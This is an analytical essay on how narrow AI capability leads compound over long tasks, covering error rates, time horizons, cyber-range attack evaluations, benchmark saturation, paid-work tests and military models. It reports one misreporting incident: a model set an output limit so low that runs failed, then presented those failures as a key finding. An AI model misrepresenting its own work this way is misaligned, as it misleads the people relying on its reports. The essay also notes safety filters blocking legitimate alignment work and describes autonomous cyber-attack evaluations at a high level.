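Here $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, and the approximation holds when $\varepsilon$ is small. A system that errs on 1% of steps has even odds of completing a 69-step task. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has even odds of completing a 138-step task, so halving a small error rate doubles the achievable length. Going from 97.5% to 98.75% accuracy adds half as many percentage points as going from 95% to 97.5%, yet each improvement roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete.

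Suppose the error rate per step is proportional to compute to the power −0.3. Halving the error rate then takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten, times as much compute, so a tenfold compute lead would let the leader complete tasks twice as long as the follower's. This exponent is only an illustration. The formula relating capability to time horizon in the previous section implies that a tenfold lead allows tasks about four times as long, which would correspond to an exponent of 0.6.

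If the follower makes twice as many errors per step as the leader, its success rate on any task is the square of the leader's. On a task the leader completes 90% of the time, the follower succeeds 81% of the time, and few customers would notice the difference. On a task the leader completes 50% of the time, the follower succeeds 25% of the time. On a task so long that the leader succeeds only 10% of the time, the follower succeeds 1% of the time and may seem to lack the ability.

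Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this first experiment, an open model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Within each model family, larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns.

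The differences were greater among models that reason before they answer. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. By the formula, GPT-5 would need an error rate per step about a fifth of Claude's. Both rates would be well under 1%, so the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

### Time horizons, and where independence fails

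Real work doesn't come in identical steps, so time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, estimates these horizons from mostly software tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

Both horizons have grown exponentially. Sinha and colleagues report that METR originally found the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a follower seven months behind the leader can do tasks about a third as long.

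If mistakes came at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1.4% of it. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. With a constant error rate, the horizon would then be at least five hours at 80% reliability and at least 14 minutes at 99%. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* put the actual figures at under four hours and under five minutes.

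The shortfall at high reliability occurs because current models cannot do certain tasks at all, including some quick ones, an explanation thezvi also gives. A few impossible short tasks lower the 99% horizon while barely affecting the 50% one. A time horizon therefore reflects both task length and the chance that a task contains something the model can't do.

The steps within a single task are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because the text they had to keep track of grew longer. To test whether earlier mistakes also contributed, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models also showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering did not. For models without that training, the formula $p^n$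 overstates success on long tasks.

A system that can notice and repair its mistakes, or try again, succeeds more often than its error rate suggests. According to thezvi, if a model can do a task at all, engineers can probably make it do so reliably, provided something can check the result. The 50% horizon is therefore a fair guide for work such as searching for a mathematical proof, where a wrong attempt does little harm and a checker can reject it. A surgeon's assistant or a missile's guidance system gets only one chance, so even the 80% horizon overstates the length of task it can be trusted with.

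### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The clearest real example of a chained task is "The Last Ones", a test for which AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It measures both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which the model completes all 32.

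In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions, which Mythos Preview achieved in 3 of its 10 runs. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) added results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

The last column of the table shows how many of ten runs each model would be expected to finish if its average were the same but every step were equally reliable.

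| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions in 10 runs | Completions expected with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Best US models by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | 8.0 |

Average progress rises fairly evenly down the table, while the completion rate rises from zero to more than 60%. The best American models got less than twice as far as Opus 4.6 on average, but Opus 4.6 never completed the whole task and they completed it in most attempts.

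Every model finished fewer runs than the equal-steps calculation predicts. With ten runs each, any one of these shortfalls could be chance, but together they suggest that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. Some runs may also have stopped because the model reached its inference compute limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), rather than because it made a fatal mistake.

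More inference compute helps models complete more steps of a cyber attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven earlier models, found that raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the smaller allowance and 16 with the larger one. With the larger allowance, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, so on this test, ten times the inference compute helped about as much as switching to the better model.

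OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that a model can start completing the long task after improving only a little on short ones. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level single tasks, against 52.4% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack, which GPT-5.4 had never done, in 2 of 10 runs. In later testing, GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6. Mythos Preview improved without the release of a new model, so outsiders who count releases can miss when a developer crosses a threshold.

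A low completion rate matters more when failure has serious consequences. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. At that rate, ten more runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts cost only money. In a defended network, the first failure might alert the security team, so the difference between one success in ten and six in ten would matter much more.

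In December 2026 AISI announced a much more abrupt jump. It had built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

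On shorter tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had looked much closer. The security firm Irregular tested both, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that they succeeded on 94% and 100% of individual network-attack tasks, respectively, 85% and 100% of tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51% and 52% of tasks that involved evading detection. Irregular and AISI used different tests, so these rates can't explain the Zero Energy result exactly. But a model that succeeded at each of 32 independent steps 94% of the time would complete all 32 only 14% of the time, so a model with that score could easily fail a long task nearly every time.

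Compounding may not be the whole explanation, because a task can also depend on a single idea and become routine once a model has it. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by ARC Prize, measures whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes "a more binary-like pattern" in frontier models: once a model has grasped how an environment works, it generally completes it about as efficiently as a person would. When a task depends on one idea in this way, average progress gives little warning that a model is about to succeed.

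The Zero Energy result has important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many, including that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Irregular likewise found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. None of this explains the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed at the same goal on the same network.

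### The lag on one kind of task

If abilities arrive at different times, a follower can be further behind on one task than on another. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On short tasks that each require a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. The shorter lag equals Epoch's average for open-weight models, and the longer one suggests that followers have more trouble with long chains of steps. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence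 because it rests on only a few networks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

How far behind Kimi K3 was at its release in July 2026 depends on the measure. It completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which puts it five months behind. But it also completed the whole 32-step attack once, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. Someone who only cares whether a Chinese model can do the task at all would use the shorter figure.

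The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, but it did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Because the overall score includes partial credit, it hides the difference that matters most to an attacker or a defender. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far on such attacks, which would fit the tendency of distilled models to do worse outside the popular benchmarks.

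AISI warns against generalizing from these lags to other abilities. The general lag on the capability index is still a reasonable first guess for an untested task, but the cyber results show it can be wrong by months in either direction.

### Who has an ability first, and for how long

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown provide a simple model of how abilities spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the money an AI developer invests in training compute, $I$, and work out the performance $P$ of the resulting model:

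$$P = f_a\big(f_h(I)\big)$$

Here $f_h$ stands for hardware prices, which determine how many operations a given sum of money buys, and $f_a$ for algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance those operations yield. As both improve over time, any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Any given budget also buys better performance, so those who were already ahead advance further (the performance effect).

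The access effect can be very large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. If costs kept falling at this rate and budgets stayed fixed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present performance in about 21 months. Followers usually take less time because they also increase their budgets.

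Pilz, Heim and Brown then imagine a "Capability X" that a model acquires once its performance passes a threshold. The largest investor crosses the threshold first and faces less competition, or even has a monopoly. A company with a moderate budget crosses it later, and eventually individuals can afford to as well. By then the largest investor has new abilities that the others still lack.

AI companies already use thresholds of this kind in their safety rules. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below that level. Both Astra models are above it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

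To see what the model implies for two close rivals, suppose the leader's best AI system scores 150 on the Epoch index and the follower's scores 145, about the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. If both gain 16 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, the follower is 5/16 of a year, or 3.8 months, behind. The table shows what happens for three tasks that require different levels of capability.

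| Score the task requires | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Who can do the task today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 7.5 months ago | 3.8 months ago | Both |
| 148 | 1.5 months ago | In 2.3 months | Only the leader |
| 160 | In 7.5 months | In 11.3 months | Neither |

Only the leader can do a task whose threshold lies between the two rivals' levels. Here that advantage lasts 3.8 months, of which 1.5 have already passed. As both rivals advance, the five-point gap between them passes over every threshold in turn, so a steady lead gives the leader each new ability 3.8 months before its rival. Whether any of these head starts is valuable depends on what the leader can accomplish in that time.

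If the follower grew by 12 points a year instead of 16, it would need 15 months to reach 160, and the leader would be the only one with that ability for 7.5 months, twice as long as before.

Real thresholds are also less sharp than those in the table, and Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge that most are gradual. On the figures used earlier, a five-point gap means that the leader can complete tasks about twice as long as those the follower can. By the rule of squares, when the leader reaches a 50% success rate on a task, the follower already succeeds 25% of the time. If failures matter little, the follower can make up much of that difference by trying more often, so the leader may never be the only one with the ability. Sole possession is more plausible for tasks that allow only one attempt or depend on an idea the follower's model never produces.

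The leader can also lose its monopoly early. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that developers can sell access to a model or publish its parameters for anyone to download, and that thieves can steal the parameters. A follower who gets the model in any of these ways doesn't need to train one. But leaders increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret and have raised their spending faster than others, both of which lengthen the lag.

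Zero Energy may soon provide a real measurement. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level of cyber ability during 2027, roughly four to sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But AISI still has to test other companies' models on the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). One of those models may already be able to do the same.

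## What does a benchmark lead show once the tests saturate?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat Zero Energy in every completed run, so that test can't show which of them is the better attacker. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Several tests that almost every model failed at first have become saturated in little more than a year. Narrow gaps on the leaderboards of saturated tests are poor evidence that rivals have become equally capable.

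### The same lead at three points on a curve

Suppose a leader is five points ahead of its follower on Epoch AI's index, which means it can complete tasks about twice as long. Both take a test whose logistic curve has a slope of 0.2 per index point. If the leader's capability equals the test's difficulty, the leader scores 50% and the follower 27%. On a much easier test with the same slope, they might score 98% and 95%. On a much harder one, they might score 5% and 2%, and most people would conclude that neither model can do the tasks.

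The lead is still visible at the ends of the curve, but it is harder to measure there. If the leader scores 98% and the follower 95%, the follower makes about two and a half times as many mistakes, and if they score 5% and 2%, the leader succeeds about two and a half times as often. With few questions, luck can produce or hide either difference. A tester needs about 34 questions in the middle of the curve, and about 260 at either end, for the gap to be twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). Many of the hardest benchmarks have fewer questions than that.

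The table shows what happens over two years if both models gain 16 index points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, and the follower stays five points behind.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 16.8% | 6.9% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 18 | 83.2% | 64.6% | 18.6 |
| 24 | 96.1% | 90.0% | 6.1 |

The follower was 3.8 months behind the whole time, but anyone who watched only the scores would think that the leader pulled away in the first year and the follower caught up in the second.

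The curve can also make steady progress look like a breakthrough, even without any emergent ability. With a steeper slope of 0.5, a model's score rises from 8% to 92% as its capability increases by ten points, which takes seven and a half months at the same pace. Over the previous seven and a half months, the score would have risen only from almost zero to 8%.

Such jumps should largely disappear when results are averaged over many tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result may not hold for work that involves drawing,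 editing video or operating other software.

### A ceiling on the test or on the task

A leader and a follower can both score near 100% either because the test has no questions hard enough to separate them or because doing the task better has no further value. The leader has lost its advantage only in the second case.

Improving software that reads handwritten digits now adds little value. Banks and post offices have used such software since the 1990s, and modern systems get well over 99% of digits right on the standard test. A laboratory with a thousand times its rival's compute could not sell a bank a digit reader worth much more than the rival's.

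In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Both Epoch and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, call the test saturated.

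That rise doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. GPT-5, released a month after the test, scores 150 on the Epoch index, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On a curve with a slope of about 0.35, those 19 points are enough to take a model from 5% to 98%. The comparison is only rough, because Epoch changed the problems in between. Its revision dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Such errors can also create a false ceiling, since a perfect mathematician would score 90% on a test if a tenth of its answer key were wrong.

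Mathematicians still have plenty of problems they would like solved. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems that nobody has solved. Two models that both score 98% on Tier 4 might differ greatly on these, and the better one would be worth a good deal to anyone who needed the answers.

For many everyday uses, by contrast, the best models may already be nearly as useful as a model can be. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise argue that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. Once extra quality stops mattering, buyers choose by cost. IBTimes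 UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. If so, a programmer with ordinary work would have little reason to pay for Astra.

### Changing the test changes the lead

A lead that barely shows at one difficulty setting of a video game can be clear at another. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game with a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that at the base difficulty, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of their games within six months, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% at that level, so the leading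 models still have plenty of room to improve.

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, changing the software around the model made more difference than changing the model. When the test was released in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which connects every company's model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model retains during a long session.

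OpenAI cites the higher figure in its announcement. The change of harness added 37 percentage points, more than the 33 points that separate Astra from Opus 5 in a like-for-like comparison. The higher score indicates what Astra can do with good tools, but the lower one is a better measure of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, because Opus 5 might also have gained from software made to suit it.

Indexes that combine several tests can shift for similar reasons, so a lead can disappear without the trailing model improving. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.1 led it by 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's index. Four days later, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added new tests, which cut the lead to 57 to 55. Three days after that, further changes to the index produced a tie at 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

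The two models are also good at different things. In Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra leads 65% to 53% on a scientific computing test and 41% to 31% on an office automation test. Fable leads 65% to 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. Their order can also depend on how much inference compute they use. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, notes that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting but tied with its main rivals at a lower one.

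### Would a client accept the work?

Tests based on paid work are further from saturation. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system's work met that standard on only 2.5% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

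By July 2026, the results had begun to spread out. GPT-5.5 produced acceptable work on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, which was based on the 218 projects judged by then.) GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are only about four points apart on the Epoch index, but Fable 5 produced acceptable work on about 38 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15.

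A logistic curve with a slope of about 0.26 would turn a four-point lead into this difference, so the result needs no special explanation. But it doesn't show that Fable 5 is two and a half times as useful at work in general. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both models on office workflows in areas such as human resources and customer service, checking whether the company databases ended up in the right state. Fable 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.5 scored 47%. A lead should be easiest to see when scores are near 50%, yet this one was small. The freelance projects probably rely more on visual skills in which the two models differ.

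Human judges were important to the RLI result. An AI judge that the researchers calibrated on earlier models passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, more than twice the rates human judges gave. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems are still weak at. The AI judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it might help to track relative progress.

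Results on the freelance projects also limit what a lead in time horizon can show. On RLI, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. If one developer's model can handle coding tasks twice as long as a rival's model can, it may therefore still have no advantage on a short job such as transcribing music.

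Much of the gap between exam scores and usable work comes from the last few requirements of a job. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks based on projects lasting several weeks. The relevant facts are scattered across thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, and a rubric lists the criteria each answer must meet. Claude Fable 5 met more of these criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, or about three, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that emerged only from combining several sources, and a manager might not notice the omissions either.

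Epoch AI found something similar when it tried to automate its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch could hand over a task only if the work met all of them.

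The requirements the models missed were often the hard ones, so a score of 65% does not mean they had done 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who has to find and fix such a mistake may save little time by using the model.

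In November Epoch tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then topped its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. So topping the index did not yet mean a model could replace an employee on these tasks. The leading models may still have been better assistants. In the October test, leading closed models did well on clearly defined coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

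The one exception was making a basic chart, which Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch therefore partly automated that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test. The decision was sensible, but it leaves only the tasks that AI still fails. If Epoch keeps removing tasks this way, AI could keep failing the test while taking over more and more of the organisation's work.

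### Noise, narrowness and tools

Someone who trusts exam-style benchmarks could fairly object to putting so much weight on work tests. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a tiny sample of office work, and with one attempt at each, luck affects the results. One more success on AA-Briefcase would raise Fable 5's rate of complete solutions by a third. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page also labels that benchmark "Not enough info".

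The choice of jobs matters even more. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three work tests in February 2026. The top score was 4% on RLI, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. RLI favours multimedia projects because its judges need to see or hear the result. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, while GDPval covers 44 occupations and counts ties with a human expert as successes. All three tests use self-contained assignments, so Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score would not mean AI could do a whole job, which also involves changing instructions and conversations with colleagues.

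Tools and budgets also affect the scores. In the first RLI tests, models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By the July tests, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise the work. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from this better set-up. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, although its tokens cost more. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, but IBTimes UK notes that the two scores covered 122 and 113 tasks respectively and used different effort settings.

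Work tests can also be too hard to separate the leaders. On the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, every system in the original study scored zero, including Fable 5, according to The College Fix's *Far from human-level*. Of two models that score zero there, one might be a month from its first success and the other two years. Whether a test consists of exam questions or paid projects, it is more useful for comparing two laboratories if they score 20% and 40% than if both score 0% or both score 98%. A pass on a work test also matters to buyers.

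Designing such a test is getting harder. Greg Burnham argues, in a piece listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who still outperform the AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave up short tasks, and also breadth, for GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. The top score was 12% at its launch on 1 November. Kan and colleagues report that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

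The models' safety filters lower both scores because they sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also published a ranking without those fields, and consider either ranking defensible. A refusal is as useless as a failure to an ordinary customer, but a developer can switch the filters off for itself or for a government, as AISI's testers did on Zero Energy. Public scores in these fields can therefore understate what the leader can do.

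## When does better AI change the military balance?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that a slight advantage can bring a disproportionately large reward when one side's gain is the other's loss. If two aircraft flown by AI fight each other, the outcome depends only on which one is better, so an improvement too small to show up on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions may still be enough to win most of the fights. But few wars consist of duels between evenly equipped machines, and the less the fighting resembles such a duel, the less certain a lead in AI is to decide the war.

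### Duels between machines

On the Elo scale from chess, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Only the difference matters. A player with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of games, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how many of these points extra compute buys. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, at Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. On every board size, the best ratings started flat at the level of random play, rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and flattened again at perfect play. On the rising part, the odds of winning for a player with $R$ times its opponent's compute are

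$$\frac{P}{1-P} = R^{500/400} = R^{1.25}$$

A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games (Jones rounds this to two-thirds), one with ten times the compute wins 95%, and one with a hundred times wins 99.7%. Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that game exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if compute mainly gave a player more strategies to choose from.

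Unlike a benchmark score, a win rate can stay the same while both players improve. A player that always has ten times its opponent's compute keeps winning 95% of games until the weaker player approaches perfect play. On the 9-by-9 board, a player trained on a single gaming graphics card reached that point in under three hours, after which more compute gave no further advantage. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a lead lasts longer in a more complicated contest. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

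The side that is behind can make up for weaker training by running its AI longer on each problem. In the board game Hex, about 15 times as much compute during play compensated for having a tenth of the training compute. Officers planning a campaign overnight could wait for the extra computation, but there would be no time for it in an interceptor missile with two seconds left.

Hex also gives both players the same pieces and a full view of the board, so the better program wins. Elo ratings rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Weapons can be more like rock-paper-scissors, where, as Jones notes, ratings carry no information. For example, a drone swarm that destroys tanks might be helpless against radio jamming that wouldn't affect a tank.

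### Quality against numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of two forces shooting at each other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the number of units on each side, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the rate at which each unit on that side knocks out enemies. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

It follows that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger value of quality times numbers squared wins. This is Lanchester's square law. Suppose better AI makes each of the leader's 100 drones twice as effective as the follower's. The follower can match them with $\sqrt{2}$ times as many, or 141 drones. If the follower has only 100, it loses all of them and the leader has 71 left. A side outnumbered three to one would need drones nine times as effective to match its opponent.

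The law assumes that every unit can see and aim at every enemy unit, that it kills them one at a time, that losses build up gradually, and that neither side brings in reinforcements. When both sides fire blindly into an area, numbers matter no more than quality, so it takes twice as many units to offset doubled quality. Some analysts use an intermediate exponent of 1.5, which means it takes 1.59 times as many. None of these versions fits a whole army, because an army never has all its units in action at once. Robert Helmbold's statistical work on historical battles found that the ratio of forces is a poor predictor of who wins.

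Compute can contribute to both quality and numbers in this formula. Training compute improves the software in each drone. Inference compute runs more copies of that software, but extra copies add to a force's numbers only if there are drones for them to fly, which depends on industrial capacity.

Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume in *AI Sovereignty* that a country's power in AI follows its total compute, but their comparison with fighter aircraft gives more weight to quality. They write that a fleet of mostly fifth-generation aircraft would fare well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. That fits poorly with Lanchester's square law, probably because of stealth and long-range missiles. The law assumes that both sides fire throughout, but an aircraft that can fire before the enemy detects it can destroy opponents before they shoot. AI that lets one side detect the other first could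 therefore give it a larger advantage than the square law predicts.

Missile combat also has a threshold, which is the number of missiles the defender can intercept. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies Lanchester's laws to drones, along with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval analyst. The salvo equations subtract the missiles a fleet can intercept from those fired at it. If a fleet can stop 20 missiles, a salvo of 20 does no damage and a salvo of 24 scores four hits. When the two sides are this closely matched, a 20% improvement in the attack or the defence can decide whether the fleet is hit. If the attacker could fire 60, the same improvement would matter much less, because 40 missiles would get through without it.

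### Armies have to use the technology

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that force employment, the doctrine by which an army uses its forces in battle, does as much to determine the outcome as the size of those forces and the sophistication of their weapons. *Military Power* (2005), a review of his book of that name, summarises the theory. According to another review, the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, Biddle tested it on three battles that seemed to favour rival explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, a failed British offensive in Normandy in 1944, and the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. His theory explained all three better than the rival explanations did.

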